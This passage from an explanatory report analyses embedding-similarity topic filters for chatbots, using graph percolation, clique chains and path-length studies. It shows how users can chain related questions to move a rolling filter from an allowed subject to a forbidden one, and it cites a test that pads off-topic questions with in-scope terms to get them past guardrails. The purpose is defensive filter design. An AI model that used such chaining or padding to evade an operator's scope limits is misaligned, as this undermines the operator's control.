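| 0.65 | All five subjects | 100% |

The bottleneck similarity of recipes and civil engineering is 0.66, more than four times their direct similarity. A rolling rule with a threshold of 0.65 lets a conversation move from recipes to civil engineering. At 0.70, the rule stops the conversation between the salt trade and Roman roads. The link from Roman roads to civil engineering still exists at 0.70, but a user who starts from recipes can't reach it.

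Whether a threshold of 0.70 is safe depends on the list of subjects. Suppose we add the Via Salaria, a Roman road named after salt, and it scores 0.78 with the salt trade and 0.75 with Roman roads. A user can now go around the weakest link, which raises the bottleneck similarity to 0.70, so the rule set at 0.70 leaks. Adding a subject can never lower a bottleneck similarity, because every old chain still exists. The value calculated from a list is therefore a lower limit on the true value. If it is at or above the filter's threshold, the operator has found a working chain. If it is below, a working chain may still exist through subjects missing from the list.

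The length of the list affects the whole plot in the same way. At a fixed threshold, a subject's number of links grows in proportion to the number of subjects it could be linked to. If 200 subjects average half a link each, 2,000 subjects drawn from the same range will average about five. In a random graph, that increase would join scattered clumps into one network containing almost every subject, without any change in the filter. An operator can check for this by running the sweep on a random half of the list and then on all of it. If the largest component holds a noticeably bigger share of the full list than of the half, a longer list would probably be even more connected.

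### Why similar subjects join up later than random nodes

The formula for random graphs assumes that links are placed at random, but similarity links tend to cluster. If bread resembles both dough and yeast, then dough and yeast probably resemble each other, and the link between them adds no new subject to the component. Many links in a similarity graph therefore tend to connect subjects that already belong to the same group.

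Geometry alone has this effect, but the effect weakens as the number of dimensions grows. Dubin, Gorski and Michelen (2026) study graphs that link randomly placed points if they lie within a fixed distance of each other, in *The geometry of the giant component of random geometric graphs*. They cite simulations in which a giant component appears at an average of 4.5 links per point in two dimensions, 2.7 in three and 1.2 in ten. As the number of dimensions increases, the required average approaches one link per point, as in a random graph. Embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so the random-graph formula would be nearly right if subjects were spread evenly through the space.

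Subjects gather in clumps, however, and clumping affects connection in a more complicated way. Serrano and Boguñá (2006), in *Clustering in complex networks. II. Percolation properties*, compared networks that had the same distribution of links but different numbers of triangles (three nodes all linked to one another). When the triangles were few and mostly separate, the network needed more links before a giant component appeared. When many triangles shared the same links, the giant component was smaller than in a network without clustering but much harder to destroy. Removing a small fraction of the links at random shrank it quickly, but a core survived well beyond the point where the unclustered network fell apart.

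A similarity graph is presumably heavily clustered, so raising the threshold should cut off outlying subjects fairly soon but leave a dense core connected. The comparison with networks that lose links at random isn't exact, because a higher threshold removes the weakest links. If those are mainly the bridges between clusters, raising the threshold will separate subjects more effectively than random removal would.

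The result also depends on whether the graph uses a threshold. Search software often returns an item's few nearest neighbours, and an operator might build the graph from those instead. Hayasaka (2015), in *Explosive percolation in thresholded networks*, compared the two methods on share prices, airline traffic, gene activity and brain scans. Linking every node to its five nearest neighbours joined nearly all the nodes together, and the giant component appeared at about the point where each node was linked to its nearest neighbour and began to gain a link to its second nearest. A single threshold for all pairs left many separate pieces, even with a similar number of links. This is because every item has a nearest neighbour, however distant, while a threshold can leave an unusual item with no links. A graph of nearest neighbours will therefore exaggerate what a threshold filter lets through.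 It also means that a filter that admitted any of the five subjects nearest to the previous one would restrict very little.

### What happens with encyclopedia pages and tokens

Wikipedia is the largest collection of subjects on which researchers have run such a sweep. In *Wikipedia information flow analysis reveals the scale-free architecture of the Semantic Space* (2011), Masucci, Kalampokis and colleagues analysed the roughly two million entries in the English edition of June 2008. They removed common words such as articles and pronouns, reduced the rest to their dictionary forms, and measured the distance between two pages by how much their word frequencies differed. They linked the closest pairs first, then gradually raised the maximum distance for a link.

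The network reached its percolation threshold at about 362,000 pages, when its two largest clusters merged into a giant cluster of 57,800 pages. This cluster contained 16% of the pages in the network and about 3% of the encyclopedia. The other pages in the network formed about 44,500 separate clusters. Pages had an average of about 1,743 links by then, whereas a random graph reaches its threshold at an average of one link per node.

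Most of the links were inside clusters of very similar pages. The giant cluster formed from 38,500 pages about places in the United States and 19,300 about living species. These pages tend to be short and follow a pattern, so one tree "endemic to Sri Lanka" differs from another by only a few rare words. More complex pages were generally in smaller clusters. The subjects someone might raise with a recipe assistant, such as the salt trade, are probably more like those complex pages than like a list of villages, and at this distance most of them would not have been in the giant cluster.

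But a topic restriction should prevent this kind of merger. It created a chain from American towns and rivers to plants and insects, which almost nobody would call the same subject. Masucci and colleagues also calculated the network's minimum spanning tree, the set of links that joins all the pages with the smallest total distance. The best chain between any two pages runs along this tree. They found that a very general entry such as "nature" had few links in the tree but connected more specific entries. General subjects therefore belong on an operator's list, even if customers rarely ask about them directly.

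Masucci and colleagues compared word counts, so we can infer little from their distances about the cosine threshold of a modern filter. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (Hu, 2026) used embeddings, but of much smaller units. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and stores an embedding for each. Hu took these embeddings from six openly available models with vocabularies of about 128,000 to 201,000 tokens, linked tokens whose cosine similarity exceeded a threshold, and varied the threshold from 0.05 to 0.95.

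At an average of one link per token, the largest component held 0.6% to 5% of the vocabulary. It reached half of the vocabulary at about 6 to 11 links per token, compared with 1.4 in a random graph. To test whether this came from what the models had learned, Hu generated random embeddings with the same average and pattern of variation as each model's embeddings. The trained embeddings were considerably more fragmented than the random ones. With the same number of links, the largest component held 2% to 13% of the real tokens, compared with 17% to 55% of the random ones.

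Some of this fragmentation is an artefact of the vocabulary. Between 26% and 42% of the links joined tokens that differed only in capitalisation or surrounding spaces, and nearly all of the 100 best-connected tokens in each model were punctuation. But when Hu merged the variants of each word into one node, the largest component still held only 2.9% to 11.9% of the nodes, compared with 22% to 63% for random embeddings treated the same way.

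Hu's results count against the idea that everything connects as soon as subjects have one or two links each, but they are less reassuring for an operator than they might seem. At 11 links per token, a token resembles fewer than one in 10,000 of the others, yet half of the vocabulary was already in one component. A usable filter has to accept a much larger share of possible follow-up questions. The threshold at which the network breaks up also varies by model. More than 99% of the tokens in gpt-oss-20B stayed connected at thresholds up to about 0.4, while the networks for the other five models broke up at much lower thresholds.

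Token embeddings of this kind are fixed before the model reads any text, whereas a filter embeds a whole message in context. *Do Large Language Models Play Six Degrees of Separation?* (2026) compared the tokens of a text with one another at different depths inside a model, using similarity thresholds from 0.75 to 0.91. In Phi-3-Mini, the deep layers switched sharply to a highly connected state as the threshold changed. Some extra similarity is expected because tokens from the same text share a context. Still, the abrupt change is a reason not to assume that the slow joining Hu found in fixed embeddings will also appear in embeddings of full sentences.

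Nearly all the texts in a collection on related subjects can join into one connected network. *The interconnectedness of the economic content in the speeches* (2020) linked speeches by US presidents when the cosine similarity of their economic vocabulary was statistically significant. All but six of the 948 speeches belonged to one connected component.

| Network | Average links per node | Share of nodes in the largest component |
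|---|---|---|
| Random graph | 1.4 | 51% |
| Tokens in six language models (Hu) | 1 | 0.6–5% |
| Tokens in six language models (Hu) | 6–11 | 50% |
| Wikipedia pages in the network (Masucci and colleagues) | 1,743 | 16% |
| Presidential speeches (*The interconnectedness of the economic content in the speeches*) | 326 | 99% |

About a third of all possible pairs of speeches were linked, so a single large component is unsurprising. The pages averaged far more links than the speeches, but these joined less than 1% of possible pairs and fell mostly within clusters. An operator therefore can't judge from the average number of links whether subjects are connected. A chatbot for one trade may well resemble the speeches more than the encyclopedia, since its customers' messages share much of their vocabulary.

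### How people's associations hold together

People choose the steps in a conversation, and they may connect subjects that an embedding model does not. In *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?*, Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues (2026) compared the associations of 81 psychology students with those of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which they tested in March 2025. The students had one minute each to name animals, name fruit and vegetables, and give words they associated with "building" and "notebook". GPT-4o received the same tasks in 81 separate chats.

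The researchers gave two words a strong link if the same participants tended to produce both. They filtered the networks for GPT-4o, the more original students and the less original students so that all three had the same number of words and links. Then they raised a threshold in steps of 0.01, removed the links below it, and measured the largest component each time. The area under the resulting curve shows how well a network stays connected as its weaker links are removed. It averaged 77.9 for GPT-4o, 85.2 for the less original students and 85.8 for the more original ones.

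GPT-4o's network broke up sooner than those of the two student groups, and the gap between the model and the students was more than ten times the gap between the two groups. If subjects of conversation follow the same pattern, an operator who asks a language model to suggest plausible chains will miss some that people would follow. That is a big assumption, because the networks contained common words from four narrow tasks, and the 81 chats all came from one model rather than from 81 different people. The filtering method also starts from a connected network, so the comparison can show how quickly a network breaks up but not whether all the associations were connected to begin with.

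### Requiring similarity to several recent subjects

An operator might try to break chains by requiring each new message to resemble all of the last two, three or four subjects, not just the most recent, and requiring those subjects to resemble one another. Someone who had moved from salt to the salt trade could then go on to Roman roads only if Roman roads also resembled salt.

Network theory describes which subjects such a rule can reach. A clique is a set of nodes in which every pair has a link. Two cliques of the same size are neighbours if they differ in exactly one node, and a clique chain is a series of neighbouring cliques. For example, bread, yeast and beer might form a clique of three. Replacing bread with brewery gives yeast, beer and brewery, and then replacing yeast with pub gives beer, brewery and pub. Each replacement keeps two of the three words, but after two replacements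 the chain has moved from bread to pubs.

If a rule compares each message with the last two distinct subjects, every message it admits forms a clique of three with them. The filter then drops one of the two older subjects, and the next message has to form a clique with the two that remain. The conversation can therefore move only along a chain of cliques of three. If the rule checks three, four or five recent subjects, the chain consists of cliques of four, five or six. The subjects have to be distinct because a user could otherwise fill the filter's memory with repeated questions about beer.

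Valba and Gorsky (2022), in *K-clique percolation in free association networks*, measured how far such chains extend in people's word associations. Their main data came from the Small World of Words project, in which participants saw a cue word and gave the words that came to mind. The network has 12,217 words and 352,403 links, and each link's strength is the fraction of participants who gave that response. Nearly all the words belonged to a single cluster of three-word cliques. The same was true for five-word and six-word cliques, but larger cliques did not form chains across the network.

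In a random network of this size and density, chains of three-word cliques would not span the network. They would do so only if 0.64% of all pairs among the 12,217 words were linked, and only 0.47% of pairs in the association network were. The clumping of related words delays a giant component of single links, but it helps chains of cliques form by supplying the triangles they need. An operator who relied on random-graph formulas would therefore overestimate how much protection a second or third comparison gives.

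Valba and Gorsky then removed the weaker associations. Even a low cut-off almost eliminated the clusters built from cliques of five or six words, while those built from cliques of three or four still contained all the words until the cut-off was fairly high. This suggests that a filter checking two or three recent subjects would not stop chains, even with a strict threshold. Checking four or five might, provided that the threshold also excludes weak associations, but it would probably cause many false refusals. After questions about dough, ovens, salt and freezing bread, for example, the filter would refuse any question that did not resemble all four.

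Free association is looser than similarity. People may answer "salt" with "sea", although a filter might not score questions about the two as close. Valba and Gorsky also examined a network that linked only synonyms. Even cliques of three joined only some of its words, and larger cliques formed no such clusters. A filter that demanded near-identical meaning might therefore stop clique chains with only two comparisons. A topic filter can't be that strict, because a reasonable follow-up question seldom paraphrases the one before. The scores it accepts presumably lie somewhere between synonymy and free association, but neither network shows where.

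### From words and pages to conversations

These studies used tokens, single words, encyclopedia pages and speeches rather than messages that people had sent to a chatbot. All four differ from conversations in ways that affect the result.

Tokens are the most remote from subjects, and many are only word fragments or punctuation. Hu found that when the six models wrote text, between 0.07% and 9.1% of consecutive tokens were neighbours in the network. In five of the models, neighbours followed one another less often than when Hu shuffled the tokens randomly. This is because a sentence alternates between nouns, small grammatical words and punctuation, which lie in different parts of the network. Since the links between tokens do not predict the next word, they are unlikely to predict the next question.

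Single words are closer to subjects, but they lack context. A word network has one node for "salt", whether the message is about bread or icy roads, so a chain can pass through it from one subject to the other. A filter that embeds the full message may place the two messages far apart. In this respect, word networks probably make conversational drift look easier than it is.

Each encyclopedia page has a context and covers a definite subject, but editors put neighbouring subjects on separate pages, whereas a customer can put two of them in one sentence. Wikipedia also has thousands of nearly identical pages about villages and beetles, which few people will discuss with a shop's chatbot. Those pages account for much of the giant cluster that Masucci and colleagues found. The number of possible messages, unlike the number of pages or words, has no limit, and adding nodes can only create more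 chains. A network of messages may therefore connect at a stricter threshold than a network of pages, even with the same embedding model.

An operator who keeps chat logs can build the graph from them, since they contain the wording that the filter receives. If the assistant already had a filter when the logs were recorded, many users will have given up after the first refusal. Subjects halfway along a chain will then be scarce in the logs, and the graph will look more fragmented than it is for a user who keeps trying.

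## Estimating how many steps separate two subjects

Two subjects in the same connected component may be joined by a short chain or a long one. The length matters to an operator because a curious customer may well ask four more questions after a bread recipe, but few will ask forty. The usual measure is the shortest path, the smallest number of hops from one subject to the other. In most large networks this number is small, although it depends heavily on what counts as a link.

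### Small worlds

In 1967 the psychologist Stanley Milgram asked people to get a letter to a stockbroker by passing it through acquaintances. *Analyzing and Modeling Real-World Phenomena with Complex Networks* (Costa, Oliveira and colleagues, 2008) summarizes his result as about six intermediaries between any two people, popularly known as "six degrees of separation". This is surprising because a person's friends tend to know one another, so we might expect each new acquaintance to lead back to the same circle.

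Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz explained in 1998 how a network can have both dense local clusters and short paths. If 1,000 people stand in a ring and each knows only the five nearest people on either side, a letter can move at most five places at a time. It takes 100 steps to reach the opposite side and about 50 to reach a typical person. Moving one end of a few links to people chosen at random reduces these distances sharply, because each shortcut also serves the neighbours of the two people it joins. Most people who share a friend still know each other. Watts and Strogatz found this structure, called a small-world network, in a power grid, in collaborations among film actors and in the nervous system of a worm.

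If links fall at random, a simple count gives the typical distance. A subject with *k* links reaches *k* others in one hop, about *k*² in two hops and about *k*³ in three, as long as few of them coincide. The count reaches all *n* subjects after *d* hops, when *k* to the power *d* equals *n*, and so

$$d \approx \frac{\ln n}{\ln k}$$

For 5,018 words with 22 links each, this gives 8.52 / 3.09, or about 2.8 hops. For a million subjects with 20 links each, it gives 4.6 hops. The first hop reaches 20 subjects, the second 400, the third 8,000 and the fourth 160,000, so a fifth hop is more than enough to reach the rest.

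The estimate depends little on the number of subjects and much more on the number of links each one has. Going from 5,018 subjects to a million adds fewer than two hops. With a million subjects, the estimate would be 8.6 hops if each had 5 links and 2.6 if each had 200.

At a fixed similarity threshold, however, the number of links per subject grows as the operator adds subjects to the list. Distances may therefore shrink, and the shortest path between two particular subjects can never get longer.

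### How the definition of a link changes the count

The 5,018 words come from the network in *The Large-Scale Structure of Semantic Networks*, which uses data from a study where more than 6,000 people saw cue words and wrote down the first word that came to mind. Steyvers and Tenenbaum joined two words if at least two participants had given one in response to the other. The average distance between words was 3.04 hops, a little above the estimate of 2.8, and no two words were more than 5 hops apart. "Volcano" and "ache", for example, are four hops apart, and several paths of that length join them.

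Random graphs of the same size and density averaged 3.03 hops, so the small error in the estimate is not specific to words. The real network differs from them in its clustering. Two associates of the same word were associated with each other about 19% of the time, compared with 0.4% in the random graphs.

Steyvers and Tenenbaum also built a directed version, in which a path can go only from a cue to its response. With the same participants and answers, the average distance rose to 4.27 hops and the maximum to 10. The directed version probably describes people better, since many associations run mostly one way. In *Topics in Semantic Representation*, Griffiths, Steyvers and Tenenbaum examined 45,063 associated pairs from the same kind of data and found that in 86% of them one direction was at least ten times as likely as the other. For example, "cobra" readily makes people think of "snake",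 but the reverse seldom happens. A cosine filter can't capture this asymmetry because the similarity of A to B equals that of B to A, so it would let a conversation go from snakes to cobras as easily as from cobras to snakes.

Distances were longer in networks built from two reference works. The 1911 edition of *Roget's Thesaurus* sorts more than 29,000 words into 1,000 categories, and Steyvers and Tenenbaum linked each word to the categories that contain it. WordNet, a dictionary database with about 122,000 words and 100,000 meanings, links words to their meanings, related meanings to each other (such as "maple" and "tree"), and some words to other words (such as "black" and "white"). The researchers measured distances between 10,000 sampled words in each network.

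The paper also covers networks much closer to a similarity filter. Latent semantic analysis (LSA), an early embedding method, places words according to the passages they occur in. Steyvers and Tenenbaum linked two words if their cosine similarity exceeded a threshold, which they chose so that each word had about 22 links on average.

| Network | What counts as a link | Average hops | Most hops |
|---|---|---|---|
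| Word associations, undirected | One word prompted the other, in either direction | 3.04 | 5 |
| Word associations, directed | The first word prompted the second | 4.27 | 10 |
| Roget's Thesaurus | A category contains the word | 5.60 | 10 |
| WordNet | A word has a meaning, or two words or two meanings are related | 10.56 | 27 |
| LSA, 400 dimensions | Cosine above 0.225 | 3.70 | 8 |
| LSA, 50 dimensions | Cosine above 0.614 | 4.83 | 12 |

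Some of these differences come only from how steps are counted. Roget's network links words only to categories, so moving between two words in the same category takes two hops, one up to the category and one back down. If each move from word to word counts as one step, the average falls from 5.60 to 2.80 and the maximum from 10 to 5, almost the same as for undirected associations. WordNet's long distances reflect a more substantial difference. The database has no links for associations such as bread and butter, so a path usually has to go up through increasingly general meanings and then back down.

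The average number of steps between topics therefore depends on which relations a researcher counts, and can range from 3 to more than 10 for the same language. An operator can infer very little about a filter with a cosine threshold of 0.8 from the claim that "any two concepts are three steps apart," because that figure comes from one particular set of associations.

The LSA rows are the most relevant to such a filter, although LSA is much older than the embedding models in use today. With almost the same number of words and links, the cosine networks had longer paths than the association networks. Griffiths and colleagues found the same pattern with a 700-dimensional version of LSA and 4,471 words, where paths averaged 3.65 hops for cosine similarity and 3.09 for associations.

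Steyvers and Tenenbaum also applied the same thresholds to a larger vocabulary of 92,408 words. The average number of links per word rose from 22 to between 201 and 219. They could not compute distances in a network of that size, but the estimated distance from the formula falls from about 2.7 hops to about 2.1. The formula underestimates distances in cosine networks, which averaged between 3.6 and 4.8 hops in the smaller vocabularies. Still, the direction of the change should concern an operator whose list has only a few hundred subjects.

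### What newer association data add

The density of links affects the distance between words, as French associations show. In *Semantic network analysis of abstract and concrete word associations*, Lakhzoum, Izaute and Ferrand (2021) built a network of 4,758 words, almost as many as the English one, but with fewer than 5 links per word, partly because only 1,100 of the words had served as cues. The average distance was 4.90 in the undirected version, where the formula gives 5.3, and 7.07 in the directed one. The maximum distances were 9 and 20. The researchers interpret these distances as numbers of steps, but they also describe the graphs as weighted by the strength of association, so the distances may not be pure hop counts.

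The Small World of Words project, whose English data supplied the clique results in the previous section, now covers many languages. In *The "Small World of Words" German Free-Association Norms*, Aeschbach, Mata and colleagues (2026) collected responses to 5,877 German words from about 22,000 participants. They then reduced the Dutch, English, Spanish and Chinese data to the same number of words and responses per word. Average path lengths in the five networks range from 101 to 111.

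These path lengths add up quantities that depend on link weights, which reflect how often people gave each response, so the German figure of 111 doesn't mean that it takes 111 associations to get from one word to another. The lengths can still be compared with one another, and they are similar across the five languages. They can also be compared with the 1,683 that Aeschbach and colleagues calculated for a regular lattice, a network with no shortcuts. To estimate hops, the formula can be applied to the German network, which has about 41 outgoing links per word, and it gives 2.3. For the older directed network in English, the formula gives 3.4 hops against a measured 4.27, so the true German average is probably nearer to three.

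### Hubs and words with several meanings

Most words have few links, while a small number, called hubs, have a great many. In the association network, the hubs include "food", "money", "work", "love" and "house". Steyvers and Tenenbaum explain short paths largely by these hubs, since a path between two unrelated words can often go from the first to a hub and then to the second.

Some businesses restrict their chatbot to a subject that is a hub. "Food" is among the ten most common responses in four of the six languages that Aeschbach and colleagues compared, and "money" is in all six. A recipe assistant or a bank's chatbot therefore probably starts fewer steps from other subjects than a chatbot about door hinges would. For these businesses, the average over all pairs of subjects overstates the distance from the permitted subject to others.

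Hubs work differently for people and for filters. In the directed association network, a few words receive links from a huge number of cues, but the number of responses that each cue prompts varies much less, partly because the number of people who saw each cue limits how many different responses it can have. Almost any conversation can lead to money, but from money people tend to move on to the same limited set of subjects. By contrast, a symmetric filter that allows the step from violins to money also allows the step back.

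Embeddings seem to produce weaker hubs than people's word associations do. A point in space can have only so many neighbours that are far from one another, but any number of words can remind people of money. In the LSA networks, the best-connected words had fewer links than the association hubs and were mostly different words. This is probably one reason the LSA networks had longer paths. It would be unwise to rely on hubs being weaker in a filter, because a filter scores whole messages, and a vague message such as "Can you tell me more about that?" might score fairly well against almost anything.

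Words with several meanings are the other kind of shortcut. In WordNet, the hubs are verbs with many senses, such as "break", "run" and "make". Griffiths and colleagues give the example of "asteroid", "belt" and "buckle". People strongly associate "asteroid" with "belt" and "belt" with "buckle", but hardly anyone associates "asteroid" with "buckle". The two hops lead from astronomy to clothing because they use different meanings of "belt". This type of shortcut, like the chains through "salt" in the previous section, should be less common between whole messages than between single words.

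### Similarity as people judge it

The belt example is one case of a general difficulty in representing similarity as distance. Tversky (1977) argued in *Features of Similarity* that human judgments of similarity break rules that every measure of distance must satisfy. One rule is symmetry, but people consider North Korea more similar to China than China is to North Korea. Another is the triangle inequality, which angles also obey. Under this rule, going directly from A to C is never longer than going by way of B. Tversky's example was that Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are geographically close, and Cuba was similar to Russia because of their politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all.

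Tversky proposed that people judge similarity by comparing lists of features. Two things seem more similar the more features they share, and less similar the more features only one of them has. Which features count depends on the comparison. Location matters when someone compares Jamaica with Cuba, and politics matters when they compare Cuba with Russia, so the basis of the judgment changes halfway along the chain from Jamaica to Russia.

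The example proves that similarity isn't transitive, but it is weaker evidence against the triangle inequality, as Tversky acknowledged. The inequality concerns sums of distances, and a statement that two countries are "not similar at all" doesn't supply a number to add. Yearsley, Barque-Duran and colleagues (2017), in *The triangle inequality constraint in similarity judgments*, made the claim testable. They assumed, following a well-known psychological law, that similarity falls exponentially with distance. Adding distances then corresponds to multiplying similarities, and the inequality becomes

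$$s(A,C) \ge s(A,B) \times s(B,C)$$

where *s* runs from 0 to 1. If A and B score 0.9, and B and C also score 0.9, then A and C must score at least 0.81. The researchers asked 431 people to rate pairs from 40 sets of three, such as razor, knife and fork, and concluded that human ratings can break this rule. They had chosen sets in which they expected one pair to be much less similar than the other two, so the experiment shows that violations occur but not how common they are in general.

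Word associations provide evidence on a larger scale. Griffiths and colleagues took all sets of three words in which the first prompted the second, and the second prompted the third, with a probability above some threshold. However high they set the threshold, in many sets the first word never prompted the third. Association is arguably closer than similarity to what happens when a conversation moves on, but the two are different, so this result doesn't quite test Tversky's claim.

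Cosine similarity between embeddings obeys the bound that Schubert's formula expresses, so if two links both score above about 0.707, the subjects at either end must have some similarity. At a cosine of 0.707, each step can turn 45 degrees, so two steps can make a right angle, where similarity is zero. In the LSA data, even at the lowest threshold Griffiths and colleagues examined, two words joined by two links were always more similar than 97% of all word pairs.

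An embedding model's position for an ambiguous word like "belt" is therefore a compromise. LSA ranked "buckle" 41st out of 4,470 words in similarity to "asteroid", ahead of "shower" and "impact". Such false neighbours are rare, but more often the ambiguous word is at a moderate distance from all its associates, so the bound has no effect. A strict threshold would then cut the links on both sides of the word, and the filter would lack a shortcut that is obvious to people.

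More recent embeddings have the same limitation, at least for analogies. In *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017) asked people to rate analogies between word pairs from 1 to 7. Nurse and patient resemble mother and baby, because one cares for the other. Mother and baby resemble frog and tadpole, because one is the parent of the other. But nurse and patient do not resemble frog and tadpole. Over twelve such sets, the two good analogies averaged 5.44 and 5.43, and the third averaged 2.99. The embedding models word2vec and GloVe showed no significant difference between the three.

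A person who checks only whether each message in a conversation relates to the one before can accept Cuba after Jamaica and Russia after Cuba, each for a good reason, and reach an unrelated subject in two steps. An embedding rule with a similarity threshold of 0.8 needs at least three steps to reach a right angle from the starting subject, so the rule delays the drift slightly but does not prevent it. People, however, can usually say why two subjects are related, so they can notice that the reason has changed from geography to politics.

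### Measuring distances on a list of subjects

An operator who has built a similarity graph can find the distances with a breadth-first search, a standard procedure that takes a few lines of code. The search marks the subject that opens the conversation as zero hops away and every subject linked to it as one hop away. It then marks every unmarked subject linked to those as two hops away, and continues until there are no new subjects to mark. Each subject's mark is the length of the shortest path to it, and any subject without a mark is in another component of the graph.

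On the invented map, with a threshold of 0.90, salt is one hop from recipes and civil engineering is four hops away. Lowering the threshold to 0.75 reduces the distance from recipes to civil engineering to two hops. The salt trade scores 0.77 with both, so a user can skip salt and Roman roads.

The most useful measure is the distance from each likely opening subject to the nearest forbidden one. An average over all pairs is less useful and can mislead, because it usually leaves out pairs that no path joins, so a stricter threshold can lower it. In the uneven version of the recipe chain, a threshold of 0.66 joins all five subjects in a line, with an average distance of 2 hops. At 0.70 the line breaks into two pieces and the chain no longer reaches civil engineering, yet the average drops to 1.25, which wrongly suggests that the subjects are closer together.

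### Paths that exist and paths that people find

A breadth-first search runs on the whole graph, but a user who wants to get from recipes to civil engineering sees only the conversation and has to guess at each turn which question leads in the right direction.

Jon Kleinberg studied this problem in *Navigation in a Small World* (2000). In his model, people live on a square grid, and each knows their nearest neighbours and one person further away. Anyone holding a letter knows where its target lives and passes it to the acquaintance who lives closest to the target. If the distant acquaintance is equally likely to live anywhere, short paths exist but this method fails to find them, and the number of steps grows as a power of the size of the grid. The method works well only if the chance of knowing someone falls with the square of the distance. Acquaintances are then spread evenly over all scales,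 from the next street to the far side of the country, so there is usually a way to cut the remaining distance substantially.

E-mail users seem to search in roughly this way. Peter Dodds and colleagues repeated Milgram's experiment worldwide, and Costa and colleagues report that senders relied mainly on geography early in a chain and on occupation towards the end. Success depended on the type of relationship between senders and receivers rather than on how many connections people had. Completed chains typically took about 4 steps, but the estimate rose to about 7 once the researchers allowed for abandoned chains. Completed chains are a biased sample because a long chain has more chances to fail. If half of all recipients pass a message on, a chain of seven steps is an eighth as likely to finish as a chain of four. An operator who measures leaks from chat logs will face the same bias.

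Clicking between Wikipedia articles is closer to moving between subjects. In *Human Wayfinding in Information Networks* (2012), Robert West and Jure Leskovec analysed more than 30,000 attempts at a game in which players try to reach one article from another by following links. Players were mostly efficient, though their routes differed from the shortest ones. They tended to go to a well-connected article first and then move towards the target through articles with related content. Players knew their target from the start and could see every available link, which made their task easier than steering a chatbot with a hidden threshold. But they couldn't create a missing link, which a chatbot user can do by combining two subjects in one question.

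In an embedding space, choosing each question to move closer to the target should work quite well. The threshold limits how far each link can turn, so there are no distant shortcuts to miss, and a question halfway between two subjects in meaning is probably a step in the right direction. A user can still reach a dead end where every admissible question leads away from the target. After a refusal, the user at least knows that the last step was too large.

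The shortest path is a poor guide to the conversations of people who are merely curious, because they have no target. If they choose at random among the subjects linked to the current one, then in the long run they visit each subject in proportion to its number of links, so a subject with 200 links comes up a hundred times as often as one with 2. Aimless conversations should therefore often turn to general subjects such as money, health or travel. Whether they leak depends mostly on whether those subjects are in scope, and a specialised forbidden subject four hops away may hardly ever come up.

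### From hops to conversational turns

Under a rolling rule that compares each message with the last one admitted, each hop is one user message, so a path of four hops shows that four messages after the opening one are enough. The real minimum may be lower, because the operator's list probably lacks some useful intermediate questions. However, it can't be lower than the angle between the two subjects divided by the largest angle permitted per step. Recipes and civil engineering are 80 degrees apart on the invented map, and a threshold of 0.90 permits 25.8 degrees per step, so at least four messages are necessary. The upper and lower limits agree here, but on a real list they would usually differ, and the true minimum would lie between them.

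Real conversations take longer than the minimum because people ask two or three questions about the same subject, return to an earlier subject or take a detour. If a customer asks three questions about each subject before moving on, a path of four hops takes at least 12 further messages to reach the forbidden subject. A limit on conversation length might stop that customer, but not someone who takes the direct route.

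The chatbot's own answers can shorten the route. An answer about salt in bread might mention the salt trade unprompted. If the filter counts that answer as the previous turn, the customer's next message only has to resemble that answer, so one customer message can cover two hops. How often this happens presumably depends on how verbose the chatbot is.

When all customers share a self-extending rule, the length of any one conversation hardly matters. If one customer moves from recipes to salt on Monday and another moves from salt to the salt trade on Wednesday, the store keeps both steps. Four steps might therefore involve four customers, each asking no more than one unusual question.

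Distances between words are the least reliable guide to how many conversational turns separate two subjects. The figure of 3.04 hops between English words comes from an association experiment, in which people say the first thing that comes to mind, with no purpose and no reply to wait for. A customer who wants to bake bread has a reason to stay on the subject. The figure makes it plausible that a few turns could connect very different subjects, but an operator who needs a number for a particular chatbot has to calculate it from that chatbot's messages, embedding model and threshold.

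## Choosing a design that resists chaining

An operator comparing topic filters needs to know whether a conversation can widen the range of topics a filter allows, how accurate the filter is on single messages, and how many legitimate customers it turns away. The operator can usually answer the first question from the filter's design, but needs to test the filter to answer the other two.

| Design | Can earlier messages widen what the chatbot answers? |
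|---|---|
| Fixed average of examples | No |
| Several fixed clusters | No |
| Closed list of tasks | No, if the filter matches each message on its own |
| Classifier or language model that judges relevance to a written scope | No, if it sees only the current message; possibly, if it reads the conversation |
| Fixed anchor combined with a check on continuity | Depends on how the two tests combine |
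| Answers limited to approved documents | The documents stay the same, but the model may go beyond them |
| Model trained to answer only within its domain | Possibly, unless a separate test on the answer ignores the conversation |

### A fixed average of examples

This filter uses the average embedding of a set of acceptable questions as its anchor. As with any fixed anchor, moving through a chain of related subjects doesn't help a user get an off-topic question past the filter.

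A single message can still get through. Rzepka, Muraji and Obayashi (2026), in *Evaluating Lightweight Embedding Guardrails for Cost-Effective Misalignment Mitigation*, tested filters for an assistant that answers questions about Japanese export controls. They averaged 86 questions written by an expert and chose the threshold that best separated these from 86 unrelated questions. They put up to five random export-control terms in front of each of 336 other questions that the assistant should refuse. They ran the same test on a linear classifier, which learns a flat boundary between acceptable and unrelated questions.

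| Embedding model | Refused by the fixed average, five terms added | Refused by the linear classifier, five terms added |
|---|---|---|
| bge-multilingual-gemma2 | 100% | 51% |
| bert-base-japanese | 58% | 64% |
| bge-m3 | 29% | 70% |
| sentence-bert-base | 20% | 57% |
| multilingual-e5-large | 9% | 68% |

The classifier refused more of the disguised questions than the fixed average did with four of the five embedding models in the table. Rzepka and colleagues conclude that the fixed average resists them better, but that is true only of the first model. The choice of embedding model seems to matter more here than the choice of rule.

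The 100% is also hard to interpret because the test contained only questions that the assistant should refuse, so a filter that refused everything would get the same score. With the first model, refusals rose slightly as the researchers added terms, from 98.5% with one term to 100% with five. The researchers suggest that extra terms dilute a question and push it away from the average. If so, the filter might also refuse an exporter who names five controlled components in one genuine question.

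Comparing each message with the average in-scope question works better for some subjects than others. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Triantafyllopoulos, Qu and colleagues, 2025) tested filters for chatbots that answer from a collection of documents. A rule based on distance from the average classified 99% of messages correctly when the subject was COVID-19 vaccines. It classified 80% correctly when the subject was substance use, which included drugs, mental health, treatment and recovery, possibly because few real questions are close to the average of such varied ones. A rule that used the three nearest in-scope examples classified 97.6% correctly for both subjects.

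A fixed anchor therefore stops chaining, but it doesn't guarantee that the filter is accurate. An operator who replaces a rolling rule with a fixed average still has to measure other kinds of failure.

### Several clusters, each with its own radius

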